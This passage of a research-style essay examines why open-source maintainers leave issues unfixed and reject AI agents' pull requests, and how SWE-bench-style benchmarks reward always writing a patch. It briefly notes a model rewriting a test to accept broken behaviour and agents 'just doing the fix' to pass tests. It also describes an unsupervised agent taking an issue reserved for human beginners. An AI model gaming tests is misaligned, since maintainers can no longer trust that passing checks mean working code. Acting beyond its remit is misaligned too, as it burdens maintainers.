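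Lamb is surely right that a project no longer needs beginners for the code they write, but the claim about learning is weaker. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) cites a randomised study in which developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, and those with AI assistance scored lower afterwards on comprehension and debugging. But Xing and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI help with writing code did not make novices worse at modifying code by hand. Lamb's claim depends on how an AI tutor compares with a patient maintainer, which neither study tested. Even a very good tutor could explain only what it has access to, and much of what newcomers learn in review is about how one project works.

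Lamb's account of the shortage is also a reason to train newcomers. If reviewing is the bottleneck, projects need more trusted reviewers, and these usually begin as newcomers, so training them would be worth more than before. One of the Summer of Code mentors described the programme as growing the mentors of the next generation. But the benefit comes years later, if at all, and a maintainer with forty pull requests open now may reasonably decide to deal with those instead.

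The people in this argument agree more than it suggests. Lamb and the Summer of Code mentors both want to see a track record. The maintainers at EuroPython miss teaching people, and Lamb, who says he used to enjoy reviewing, is tired of exchanges in which nobody seems to be learning. A maintainer of Apache Superset, a data visualisation project, noticed the pull requests arriving after he labelled a good first issue and opened a discussion titled *Expectations for first-time Superset pull request authors in the age of AI*. In it, sfirke does not propose banning AI-generated code, since most of the project's top contributors seem to use AI themselves.

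Lamb's project, Apache DataFusion, also still offers beginners a curated list of good first issues in its contributor guide. But under Lamb's priorities, a student with a month-old account who picks one of them and writes the patch by hand would wait behind everyone with a track record, just as an agent running from an equally new account would.

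## Why do maintainers leave known problems unfixed?

Fewer than 1% of the issues Hoshikawa and colleagues counted had a "good first issue" label, so saving work for newcomers explains very little of a typical backlog. Some of the other open issues are deferred trade-offs or low-priority faults, and often the maintainers haven't decided what to do yet. Research on triage gives some idea of how they decide, though most of it covers issues that were eventually closed.

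### Which reports lead to a fix

In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed* (2010), Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues analysed bug reports for Windows Vista and Windows 7 and surveyed 358 Microsoft employees. Developers were more likely to fix a bug if its reporter had a good reputation, or if the people handling it belonged to the same team and worked near one another. Reporters with good reputations may simply choose more serious bugs or describe them better. Still, two similarly worded reports could have had quite different chances of being fixed, and an agent reading only the text would have missed the difference.

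GitHub gives every new project a "wontfix" label for issues on which work will not continue. For *Won't We Fix this Issue?* (2019), Panichella, Canfora and Di Sorbo collected 6,330 closed issues from 279 popular C# projects. Of these issues, 1,844 had the label or a variant of it, and the researchers read 667 of those to find out why the maintainers had refused them.

Usually the maintainers saw nothing to fix. In 54 percent of the cases they considered the requested feature unnecessary or said it already existed, and in 21 percent the reported bug was not a bug. Only 63 of the 667 issues described real bugs. The maintainers judged 33 of those impossible or too much work to fix and 17 not critical, and they planned to fix another 12 later, so a "wontfix" label doesn't always rule out a later fix. In about five of the 667 issues, they explained that the change would cause further problems,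 which is the closest match to a deferred trade-off. The low number isn't surprising, because the sample contained only closed issues, and maintainers who have only put off a decision have no reason to close the issue.

Maintainers also took a long time to refuse issues, with a median of 43 days and a mean of 153. Until then, an agent would have found the issue listed as open like any other. Maintainers closed false bug reports in a median of 16 days, but took a median of 74 days to close requests for unwanted features. More than half of those requests were therefore still open after two months, and an agent could have started work on them.

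Panichella and colleagues also trained text classifiers to predict the label from an issue's title and description, with precision and recall of 90 to 93 percent. This suggests that refusals may be fairly predictable from the wording. But the researchers split the issues at random, so issues from the same project could be in both the training and test halves. The classifiers may partly have learned which projects use the label. No text classifier could have separated the four header-row issues in the first example, because they all had the same text.

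The "bug" label is not very reliable either. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) compared the categories of 7,401 resolved reports from five Java projects with the work that resolved them. They found that 33.8 percent of the reports filed as bugs were resolved by something other than correcting faulty code, such as adding a feature or updating the documentation. A partial replication, *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019), covered 11,295 bug reports and found a median of 42.3 percent.

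A user of the web server Tomcat reported that it ignored a setting. The developers responded by correcting the setting's spelling in the documentation. An agent given the same report might have changed the code to accept the misspelling, which would also have resolved the complaint.

Herzig and colleagues suspect that the categories are wrong because reporters choose them, often on a form that defaults to "bug", and developers have little reason to correct them once they have solved the problem. Every report in their sample ended in some kind of change, so the study can't show how often maintainers want no change.

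### Shortcuts that developers admit to

Programmers call a shortcut that makes later work harder "technical debt", and sometimes open an issue to record one. *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers* (Li, Soliman and Avgeriou, 2020) reports 152 such admissions in 500 issues from two open-source projects, Hadoop and Camel. The developers fixed most of these debts, in a median time of 25 hours. The mean was 872 hours, or about 36 days, so a few debts lasted far longer than the rest. Most were fixed by the people who had identified or created them.

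On this evidence, most recorded shortcuts don't need an outsider to fix them. If developers usually fix them within days, one that has been open for two years is unusual. Maintainers may have a reason for leaving it alone, or everyone may have forgotten about it, and an agent can't tell which from its age alone.

*Beyond the Code* (Xavier, Ferreira et al., 2020) studied 286 closed issues with a technical-debt label, most of them from GitLab and VS Code. These issues took a median of 16.7 days to close, compared with 4.0 for all issues in the same projects, and attracted more comments. Their fixes were about the same size, at 18 changed lines compared with 20, so the amount of code doesn't explain the wait. Longer discussion or lower priority might, but the study tested neither.

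In a survey with 30 responses, developers attributed 45 percent of the technical debts to wanting to ship earlier. Most said they had fixed a debt to reduce the extra work it was causing, so the right time for a fix may depend on what the team plans to work on next.

An agent that read only the code would have missed most of these debts. For 167 of the issues, Xavier and colleagues could check whether the repair had removed a comment in which a developer admitted the shortcut, and an automated detector found such a comment in 48 of them. One comment in VS Code reads "This can be removed once this is fixed upstream", meaning in another project that VS Code depends on. An agent that reads it learns that it should wait for the upstream fix.

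Labels for debt are also rare. In the previous six months, only 23 of GitHub's 5,000 most popular repositories had closed an issue with any of the three labels the researchers searched for. Their sample left out debts that developers never repaid, which may be less well documented.

### A slow function

The imaginary table library has a function, total(), that adds up a column of numbers. In an open issue, a user complains that it takes two seconds on ten million rows, while other libraries take a small fraction of that.

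The function is slow because it corrects for rounding. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so ordinary addition accumulates tiny errors, which total() tracks. The obvious fix, adding the numbers one after another without the correction, gives 0.9999999999999999 when 0.1 is added ten times, while the slow version gives exactly 1.

Two years ago, a maintainer made that change. The project's tests passed because they allowed for small differences. After the release, a user reported that a script for checking budgets had stopped working because it required ten equal shares to add up to exactly 1. Other users had similar checks. The maintainer reverted the change by recording a new one that undid it.

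The maintainers then discussed the alternatives on a call. They could add a separate fast_total(), but they would have to document and test two functions and keep explaining the difference. They could tell users never to test for exact equality, which is good advice, but scripts would still break for everyone who missed the announcement. They decided to wait for the next major version. They labeled the issue "performance" and left it open because total() is still slow.

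An agent today can find traces of this. The project's history contains both the change and its reversal. If the maintainer accepted Git's default message for the revert, it identifies the change being undone without the reason. The user's complaint is in a separate issue, closed after the revert. An agent could find that issue by searching for "total()", though not by reading the open issue alone. The "performance" label indicates the topic but not the decision.

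The agent could work out from the revert and the complaint together that the obvious patch once broke people's scripts. It could not know that the maintainers had considered fast_total() and rejected it, because they did that on the call. It also could not tell that they would welcome the faster version in the next major release, or how many users still depend on exact totals. An agent could carefully read every written record and still submit fast_total(), and the maintainers would have to reject it again.

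The maintainer could have left a clearer record by adding a test that ten times 0.1 must total exactly 1. An agent that tried the obvious patch would then see the test fail within seconds, without reading any history. But a failing test doesn't show whether the old result is a promise to users or an accident that nobody has fixed. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) points out that a model may also rewrite a test so that it accepts broken behaviour.

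### Reviewing takes longer than coding

A reviewer has to understand the problem, decide whether the patch solves it, and think about who relies on the old behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small fix takes a volunteer four hours to write and a maintainer half an hour to review. Reviewing is then 11 percent of the work, but it becomes 86 percent if an agent writes the fix in five minutes. A maintainer who can spare five hours a week can review ten patches, whether twelve arrive or sixty, so an extra patch for a trivial bug either waits or delays a more important one.

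Tim Saucer works on Apache DataFusion, which Lamb helps maintain. In *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much* (Saucer, 2026), he complains about people who give an open issue to an agent and post the result without any real input of their own. "I could have dropped that issue into an agent just as easily," he writes. That day he had received three pull requests for the same problem. He considered all three an "AI dump" and was spending his time trying to find out whether any person had checked them. Reviewers' time has been the bottleneck for as long as he has been involved with DataFusion.

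Saucer's remark also affects how to interpret an open issue. When all code was written by hand, a small, clearly described bug might stay open just because nobody had found time to fix it. Now that a maintainer can hand such a bug to an agent, if it is still open, the reason is probably something other than coding time. This inference doesn't hold for maintainers who refuse to use AI, or for issues that nobody has read since agents became available.

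The issue may also describe the wrong problem. Saucer lets his own agents open issues for follow-up work, and when he returns to one, he doesn't trust its analysis.

The effort of writing a patch used to limit how many patches maintainers received. Frank Wiles, a member of Django's Steering Council, calls that effort a "natural gating mechanism" in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (2026). He accepts that most contributors are trying to help, but thinks they are overwhelming the maintainers.

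Baltes and colleagues describe this as a tragedy of the commons, a phrase from Garrett Hardin's example of a shared pasture. Each herder gains by adding another animal, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so by acting sensibly for themselves they ruin the pasture. In a software project, the shared resource is reviewers' time. The contributor gains a merged change or a busier public profile, while a reviewer has to spend time checking the patch.

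The evidence comes from an earlier analysis of 1,154 posts by developers about "AI slop", meaning AI output that looks competent, takes little effort to produce and comes in bulk. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. People who discuss slop are likely to have suffered from it, so the posts illustrate the burden but don't show how common it is.

Better AI-written code would still leave maintainers with a lot to review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026 because so many were plausible but unfounded AI output. According to maintainer Daniel Stenberg, invented vulnerabilities had largely disappeared by October, but accurate AI-assisted reports still arrived in large numbers and often ran to hundreds of lines. On the Linux kernel's security list, different people using the same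 AI tools reported the same bugs.

Baltes and colleagues argue that total review time will keep growing with the number of contributions as long as a person has to check any part of each one. If maintainers came to trust AI reviewers to approve small changes on their own, accepting low-priority fixes would take maintainers much less time. Baltes and colleagues would let a tool act without human review only after a project has measured the tool's error rate and found it acceptable.

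The pasture comparison is also imperfect because maintainers can close a pull request unread, while Hardin's herders could not turn animals away. But maintainers who close pull requests unread will also reject some good work.

### Signs of overload in the records

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for the overload in 1.2 million pull requests and 822,000 issues from 294 popular repositories. (A DDoS attack disables a website by flooding it with requests.) They fitted a statistical model to weekly figures from 2023 and 2024 and projected it into 2025 to estimate what would have happened without the surge in AI contributions. They then compared the projection with the real figures.

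Contributors opened 6.8 percent more pull requests than the model projected, or about 520 more a week across all the repositories. For people who contributed only once to a project, the share of pull requests that maintainers merged was 18 percent lower than projected, a fall from about one half to two fifths.

These results are weaker evidence of a flood than the paper's title suggests. One-time contributors opened only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and repeat contributors opened almost all the others. Kibana, a tool for displaying data, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, so this one project may account for a third of the increase. The merge rate for all contributors was only 1 percent lower than projected, so maintainers probably merged more changes in total than they would have otherwise. That 1 percent fall is also hard to reconcile with the falls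 estimated in separate models, which were 3 percent for repeat contributors and 18 percent for one-time contributors.

The researchers expected contributors to open more issues too, but they opened 8 percent fewer than projected. The issue figures also failed a placebo test. When the researchers pretended the surge had begun in January 2024, they still found significant effects, so something had been changing before 2025.

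Afroz and colleagues could not see who had used AI, and they acknowledge that other changes in 2025 may have contributed. They also did not measure how long reviewers spent on each pull request, which would be the most direct test of the overload argument. They surveyed 229 people who work on open-source projects, and only 34 percent said they were likely to expand triage by rotating the work or bringing in community members. The researchers attribute this to the extra volunteers it would need.

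### "Not now" or "please help"

Outsiders can fairly object that leaving issues open without explanation is a failure by the maintainers. Maintainers who publish a list of open problems and invite contributions shouldn't be surprised when people try to solve them. Someone who reads the total() issue, finds no objection in it and spends an evening on a patch has behaved reasonably, and an agent that writes a patch under the same conditions has too.

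Contributors may not learn much from a rejection either. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) found 1,786 pull requests across 76 projects that had been marked as slop by maintainers. Two thirds of the pull requests referred to an issue. In at least 15 cases, maintainers objected that the contributor had taken an issue that belonged to someone else or was still under discussion. Raskin and colleagues write that maintainers marked or closed most of the pull requests without giving a reason, but their table counts 439 such cases, about a quarter, and 339 of those come from two projects. They suggest that maintainers gave no reason because of fatigue or a policy of not engaging.

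A short explanation would often save maintainers time. If writing "we are waiting for the next major version" takes one minute and reviewing an unwanted patch takes half an hour, such comments save time overall as long as more than one in thirty prevents a review. In the total() issue, the maintainers had already made a decision, so leaving out the explanation is hard to defend.

For many other issues, there is no decision to write down. In Panichella and colleagues' study, maintainers took a median of six weeks to refuse an issue, and presumably nobody had thought about it for some of that time. To give a reason for leaving each issue unfixed, maintainers would have to triage every issue properly, and the people who could do that also review patches. A stated reason can also go out of date, or start an argument with users who disagree.

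Closing more issues would make the list of open ones more informative. Wiles used to dislike projects that automatically closed old issues, but now finds it acceptable to automatically close issues and pull requests that don't follow the contribution guidelines. He advises maintainers to explain exactly what was wrong and to be very kind about it, and he says a light version of this is working well at Django. Automatic closing suits badly prepared submissions better than the slow function, which is a real problem with a clear description. If the maintainers closed that issue, the next user who noticed the delay might not find the earlier report and would file another.

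Until maintainers record more of their reasons, an agent can ask for them. Answering a question takes much less time than reviewing a patch, and the answer stays in the thread for the next reader. But if agents asked about every open issue in a project with several thousand, the maintainers would have a second queue to deal with.

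## How often is missing context why a pull request is turned down?

People were sending maintainers unwanted patches long before coding agents existed. To see how agents compare, several groups of researchers have read rejected pull requests and tried to work out why each one failed. A pull request is rejected for missing context when the change works but maintainers refuse it because of something the contributor did not know about the project, such as a plan to replace the module or a promise to keep the issue for a student.

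In the studies of agents that counted such cases, researchers could attribute only 1 to 4 percent of rejections to the project not wanting the change, or not wanting it yet. But across all the studies, they found no clear reason for 33 to 69 percent of rejections, so the true share could be much higher.

### Unwanted patches before agents

Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen (2014), in *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model*, analysed 166,884 pull requests to 291 projects on GitHub. Maintainers had merged about 85 percent, and the researchers read 350 of the rest to find out why they weren't merged. Of those, only 13 percent had an incorrect or missing implementation, and another 1 percent failed tests.

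In 6 percent of the sample, the change did not solve an existing problem or add anything the project needed. In 8 percent, maintainers put the proposal off for further investigation, and in 2 percent the project already had the feature. Gousios and colleagues conclude that the contributors behind these 16 percent had misjudged the project's direction. They found no reason for another 15 percent, and maintainers had in fact merged 19 percent in ways the automated search missed. Excluding those two groups raises the share to about a quarter.

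The researchers also attribute a larger share of rejections, 53 percent, to people working in parallel or to poor communication of a project's goals and practices. In about half of these, other work had overtaken the patch. Those cases are weaker evidence of missing context, because a contributor can't know that somebody will submit a better patch next week.

The best predictor of a merge was how much recent work had gone into the same files. Nobody has touched the imaginary library's old export module for months, so even a correct patch written by a person would have had a poor chance of being merged in 2014.

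Contributors with ties to the maintainers had their pull requests accepted more often. *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2014) modelled the outcomes of 659,501 pull requests to 12,482 projects. The odds of acceptance were 2.87 times as high if the contributor followed the person who closed the pull request, but only 1.17 times as high if the pull request included tests. Following someone on GitHub adds that person's activity to the follower's news feed. A pull request with the average 72 percent chance of acceptance would have about an 88 percent chance if the contributor followed the person who closed it, and about a 75 percent chance if it included tests.

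This could be favouritism, or followers may have seen what the maintainer is working on and chosen their patches accordingly, in which case the tie matters because it gives them context. The model can't separate these two explanations. Contributors who had already taken part in the project also had better odds of acceptance, and long discussions, which usually went with rejection, hardly lowered their odds.

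*Pull Request Decision Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) examined a larger sample of 3.3 million pull requests from 11,230 projects. The most important factor in the decision was whether the same person submitted the change and decided on it. Someone who merges their own work doesn't have to persuade anybody, and usually knows whether the project wants it.

*Almost There* (Steinmacher, Pinto and colleagues, 2018) uses the term quasi-contributors for people who never get a change accepted. According to a summary of the paper, *What are quasi-contributors and how common are them?*, projects had about seven quasi-contributors for every ten people who had succeeded, and in some projects quasi-contributors were the majority. Both they and the maintainers named "not needed" among the most common reasons for rejection. Their agreement is useful evidence because in most other studies, an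 outside reader had to infer the reason from the discussion.

### What happened to agents' pull requests

Most of the evidence on agents comes from AIDev, a dataset that Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan released in 2025. It contains 932,791 pull requests that OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code produced between January and the start of August that year. Researchers usually work with the 33,596 pull requests to more popular projects, those with at least 100 GitHub stars.

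*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives merge rates for the closed pull requests in this subset. From its figures, the rate works out to 77 percent for all the agents combined and 83 percent for people. Codex, which produced two thirds of the agents' pull requests, had a rate of 86 percent. The other four agents had a combined rate of 58 percent.

Many of these merged pull requests probably came from project insiders rather than strangers. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that, in a sample built from AIDev's projects, developers open Codex and Claude Code pull requests, and most Cursor ones, from their own accounts. Depending on the agent, 38 to 51 percent of review comments were on work by an owner, member or collaborator of the project. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, which don't show who assigned the work. Insiders can choose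 tasks they know the project wants, so the dataset may be of little use for understanding an agent like MJ Rathbun, which nobody at Matplotlib had asked for help.

Four groups read samples of rejected pull requests from AIDev. Nakashima and colleagues took 109 from each agent and 109 from people. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 but could open only 562. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 353 from projects with at least 500 stars, all with at least one comment from a person. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read 306 rejected bug fixes, excluding those by Codex.

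Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, collected 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code and matched them with 567 that the same developers had made without it, in the same projects. Maintainers merged 475 (84 percent) of the pull requests made with Claude Code and 516 (91 percent) of the others. The researchers then read the 92 rejected agent pull requests.

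| Study | Rejections read | Agents | No clear reason | Most common stated reasons | Not wanted, or not yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | Claude Code | 59 (64%) | Another solution chosen, 11 (12%) | 2 (2%) |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | All five | 228 (41%) | Duplicate, 142 (25%); failed checks, 99 (18%) | 24 (4%) |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | All five | 117 (33%) | Visible technical failure, 126 (36%); workflow, 110 (31%) | No separate count |
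| Nakashima and colleagues, agents | 545 | All five | 376 (69%) | Another solution chosen, 50 (9%); inactivity, 41 (8%) | 12 (2%) |
| Nakashima and colleagues, people | 109 | None | 68 (62%) | Another solution chosen, 17 (16%) | 3 (3%) |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | All except Codex | 151 (49%) | Inactivity, 53 (17%); agent failure, 23 (8%) | 3 (1%) |

The last column combines each study's closest categories. For Nakashima and colleagues, these are changes that were not in the community's interest, added no value, or had to wait. For Abujadallah and colleagues, the only such category is low priority.

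On these figures, maintainers do not turn down agents' patches as unwanted more often than people's. The one study that sorted both by the same method found shares of 2 and 3 percent, or about 7 percent for both if silent rejections are left out. Three human cases are too few for a real comparison, but they don't support the idea that agents are worse. The share was much higher in 2014, when changes that were superfluous or had to wait made up about a fifth of the rejections that Gousios and colleagues could explain. However, their sample of projects was different, and the insiders who start many of the agents in AIDev may filter out unwanted work before it becomes a pull request.

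Watanabe and colleagues' matched design has a similar limit. The same developers submitted both groups of pull requests, so unfamiliarity with the project is unlikely to explain the seven-point gap in merge rates. But they used Claude Code for a different mix of work, with more tests and more reorganising of existing code, which may explain part of the gap.

The two unwanted patches are good examples of missing context. One was technically correct, but the maintainers decided it did not address the performance bottlenecks that mattered. Reviewers rejected the other, citing the project's policy document, because the patch's large changes would not bring enough benefit.

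Watanabe and colleagues conclude that most rejections come from project context rather than flaws in the code. This conclusion can only apply to the rejections with a stated reason, which are about a third of all rejections. They also count cases where another developer solves the problem first or the pull request is too large to review as project context. An agent that knew everything about what a project wants could still be rejected for either reason.

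Some of the 24 cases that Ehsani and colleagues counted as unwanted features may be misclassified. The paper quotes two maintainers as examples, and neither rejected the feature itself. One objected that more recent work had already replaced the change, and the other would have preferred smaller pull requests.

Abujadallah and colleagues recommend that developers avoid giving low-priority tasks to agents, although they found only three rejections for low priority. They may still be right, because 53 other fixes were closed automatically after a period of inactivity. Devin, for example, closes its own pull requests after a week without activity and leaves a comment that mentions the inactivity but not why nobody replied. One possible reason is that the fix wasn't worth anybody's time, as with the header-row bug in the module due for replacement.

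The four AIDev samples come from the same pool of pull requests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate studies would be. The pull requests also date from the first seven months of 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Raskin and colleagues provide more recent data, which run to the end of July 2026. They searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with a title or label containing a term such as "slop" or "ai spam", and had 1,786 left after removing false matches. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 and typically closed the others within about six hours.

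The researchers sorted the maintainers' reasons into 23 codes and used one more for cases where no reason was given. A pull request could have several codes. One group of codes, "unaware changes", covers changes submitted without considering the project's context. In 92 cases, maintainers saw no value in the change, such as an edit to code the project was already phasing out. Another 46 changes were speculative. They fixed faults that could not occur in practice, altered behaviour the maintainers had intended, or added features nobody had discussed. Five were trivial, such as typo corrections. In the other 15, the contributor had taken somebody else's issue or one still under discussion.

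That makes 158 codes. Seven pull requests disappeared before the researchers could read them, leaving 1,779. Maintainers gave one of these reasons for at most 8.9 percent of those, which would be the share if each code belonged to a different pull request. Two Python libraries, Transformers and Click, supplied 42 percent of the sample. Without them, the upper limit is about 11 percent.

The 8.9 percent limit covers only how often maintainers gave those particular reasons, and missing context could be more common. The same table also lists 76 duplicates of open pull requests, 18 patches for issues that someone had already fixed, 141 violations of a project's AI policy and 88 of its general guidelines. A contributor who knew the project well might have avoided all of these. Adding them raises the limit to 27 percent, so the answer depends heavily on how broadly one defines context.

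A policy violation doesn't prove that the contributor was unaware of the policy. Some contributors know a rule and ignore it, and others interpret it differently, as MJ Rathbun could have done with Matplotlib's section on AI. One policy in the sample bars generative AI for first-time contributions, which is similar to reserving easy issues for human newcomers, but the table doesn't count violations of that rule separately.

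The 439 pull requests without a stated reason are far fewer than the majority that the abstract reports. Adding the 117 that maintainers rejected only because they looked AI-generated brings the share to only 31 percent. The abstract could still be right if at least 451 more pull requests received no code. That is arithmetically possible, because the codes add up to slightly fewer than the number of pull requests, but the paper mentions no such group. Outside Transformers and Click, maintainers left only about one in ten pull requests unexplained.

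### Why the true share is unknown

The largest obstacle to answering this question is that many rejections have no clear reason. Among the 545 rejected agent pull requests that Nakashima and colleagues read, 2 percent had a stated reason close to missing context and 69 percent had no clear reason. The true share could be anywhere from 2 to 71 percent, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections were due to missing context. The range for Ehsani and colleagues' sample is 4 to 45 percent.

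The estimate of about 7 percent in both studies assumes that silent rejections have the same causes as explained ones, which is doubtful. Nakashima and colleagues noticed that some contributors opened a pull request and closed it themselves on the same day without discussion. Often this was presumably a developer trying out an agent and discarding the result, so no maintainer had rejected it. On the other hand, maintainers may be more likely to explain a failed test than a low priority, since the test result is already on the page and explaining priorities can start an argument. Peralta and colleagues observe that reviewers sometimes give a change low priority without recording the decision.

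The share of rejected pull requests with no feedback also varies by agent. Nakashima and colleagues found no feedback on about 83 percent of the rejected Codex and Cursor pull requests, but on only half of Devin's, partly because Devin leaves a comment when it closes one for inactivity. In a study with more Devin pull requests, more rejections would therefore seem to have an explanation, even if maintainers behaved no differently.

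A pull request can also be turned down for several reasons at once, but most of these studies allow only one main reason for each. Matplotlib's pull request 31132 came from an unsupervised agent, took an issue meant for a human beginner, and offered a speed-up that the maintainers later decided was not worth having. One reader might classify the rejection as a matter of AI policy and another as an unwanted change. If the tests had still been failing, a third might have recorded only that, because a failed test is easier to see than an unwanted change. The counts of technical failures therefore probably include some patches that maintainers would have refused anyway.

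The people who classified rejected pull requests did not always agree. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, the two classifiers chose the same category 68.5 percent of the time. Abujadallah and colleagues needed a third person to settle 93 of their 306 cases. With only two or three unwanted patches in a sample, classifying a few pull requests differently could double that category's share or reduce it to zero.

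Raskin and colleagues warn that maintainers may give the reason that sounds most acceptable rather than the real one. A volunteer who doesn't want to review a patch may find it easier to point to a missing test than to say the problem isn't worth half an hour.

The sample is also limited to pull requests that somebody, almost always a maintainer, had marked with one of Raskin and colleagues' search terms. The terms turned up in 76 of the 10,000 projects. The sample would miss a maintainer's polite rejection of a competent patch for a reserved issue, and most rejections in projects that don't use the word "slop". It shows what annoyed maintainers in projects with many pull requests marked this way, and those maintainers may have been quicker to use the label when they disliked a change for other reasons.

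AIDev has a different bias, towards agents whose pull requests carry a recognisable mark. If a person pastes an agent's work into an ordinary pull request and removes the signature, the pull request is counted as human. None of the studies isolated agents that take an open issue in a project where neither they nor their operators have any standing, though this is the most relevant group.

All of these studies also miss unwanted work that never reaches a pull request or that gets merged. Many unwanted ideas never get past the issue tracker, such as the unnecessary features that Panichella and colleagues found among refused issues. A maintainer may also merge a harmless fix for a reserved issue because refusing it would take longer, and the dataset would record that merge as a success.

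Reviewers can also supply missing context and then merge the pull request. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged agent pull requests and found that a reviewer had asked for revisions or changed the code directly in 56. These interventions commonly dealt with missing tests, setting up automated checks, or project-specific conventions.

Farrag measured one form of this help and found that 6.5 percent of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change. The real share is probably higher, because his automated method misses many references. One reviewer, for instance, recommended a function that the project already had and used more often. Farrag found no robust difference between agents and people in how often this happened. Such comments concern how to make a change, however, so they are little evidence of whether anybody wanted it.

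### When the code gets better

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that AI plays some part in about 80 percent of the pull requests he receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, November 2026), he writes that AI-assisted fixes have improved markedly over the past year, from plainly wrong or treating only the symptoms to usually roughly right. He still finds that many agents have a habit of "*just doing the fix*", taking the shortest path to a passing test without considering the rest of the library.

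This is one maintainer's impression of one library, and he welcomes AI contributions more than many of his peers do. He runs two AI review tools on each patch before reading it closely, and he sometimes finishes abandoned patches himself. But if he is right about the trend, the 2025 figures overstate how many rejections now come from faulty code.

If agents wrote less faulty code, missing context would account for a larger share of rejections even if the agents' judgement stayed the same. Suppose an agent opens 100 pull requests, of which 30 contain faulty code and another five are sound but unwanted. If maintainers reject all 35, missing context accounts for 14 percent of the rejections. If a better model reduces the faulty patches to five, that share rises to 50 percent, although the number of unwanted changes is the same. A larger share in a future study would therefore not show that agents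 had become worse at judging which changes maintainers want.

Godot rejected one of de Icaza's own contributions under its AI rules. It was a small bug fix that his team had already used in production, and he disclosed that he had worked with AI. A researcher would probably classify this as a policy violation, but he was an experienced developer with a tested fix, and he describes the submission as a trial balloon. We learn about Godot's rules from the rejection, but very little about whether he had misunderstood what the project needed.

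He worries less about unwanted patches than most of the maintainers in this debate, because he believes that every pull request represents "a real pain point caught in the wild". Somebody hit a problem, solved it and cared enough to send the fix. He considers that a far better guide to what matters than the wishes he lists in his own issue tracker.

That reasoning works for people who use the library, but not for an agent that starts from the tracker, because it may be fixing a problem nobody has run into. De Icaza once found such an agent's work in somebody's copy of SwiftTerm, where it had apparently tried to fix all of his open issues in quick succession. He didn't think the fixes were worth merging, but the person never submitted them, so they would not appear in any study of rejected pull requests.

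## Why do agents write a patch when they should ask or hold back?

The agent that apparently tried to fix all of de Icaza's open issues treated his tracker much like a benchmark for coding agents. In SWE-bench, the best-known of these benchmarks, every task comes from an issue whose fix maintainers merged, so an agent loses nothing by always writing a patch. If developers also train agents on tasks like these, that might explain why agents write patches nobody wants. But operators often tell agents to fix things, and agents sometimes fail to notice that a patch is unnecessary, so training may not be the main cause.

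### Every task is a wanted change

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects, including Matplotlib. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each change, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

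The agent receives the issue text and a copy of the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. The researchers then run tests, at least one of which fails on the unchanged code, so an agent that leaves the code alone always fails. Asking whether anybody wants the change doesn't help either, because the standard set-up has nobody to answer.

Of the four imaginary projects with the header-row bug, only the one that simply wants it fixed would supply a SWE-bench task straight away, because the other three have no merged fix. But if a student fixed the bug at the October workshop and added a test, that issue would qualify too. Later agents would then get credit for fixing the bug in the code from before the workshop, when the maintainers wanted agents to leave it alone. The issue with the deferred trade-off would also qualify once the next major version included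 the fix. So the maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench wanted every change eventually, but not necessarily at that time or from an agent.

A few tasks may also have the wrong solution. *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* (2026) estimates that 5 percent of issues with a merged pull request have no merged fix. SWE-bench's filter doesn't catch these because it checks only that a pull request passes its own tests. Even in these cases, the maintainers had accepted a change.

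Most developers now use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 hand-checked tasks. The checkers removed issues too vague to solve reliably, which makes the scores fairer but removes many cases where a good programmer would ask a question. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on its public leaderboard by September 2025, and another 79 on the leaderboard for a smaller set. Companies had submitted half of these 212 entries.

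Newer benchmarks mostly extend the same idea. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors that cover other programming languages, issues with images, and longer tasks. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), agents have to find the bugs themselves, but they still get credit only for fixes that maintainers merged. The benchmark doesn't penalize extra changes, because its creators can't reliably tell an unnecessary change from one that repairs a real but unreported bug. That is a sensible reason, but without a penalty, an agent can make any number of unwanted changes as long as the project's existing tests still pass.

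### Does training on these tasks cause the habit?

Because of how researchers select such tasks, an agent's score on them doesn't measure whether it can recognise an unwanted change. The claim that training on these tasks also makes agents too ready to act is so far only a hypothesis.

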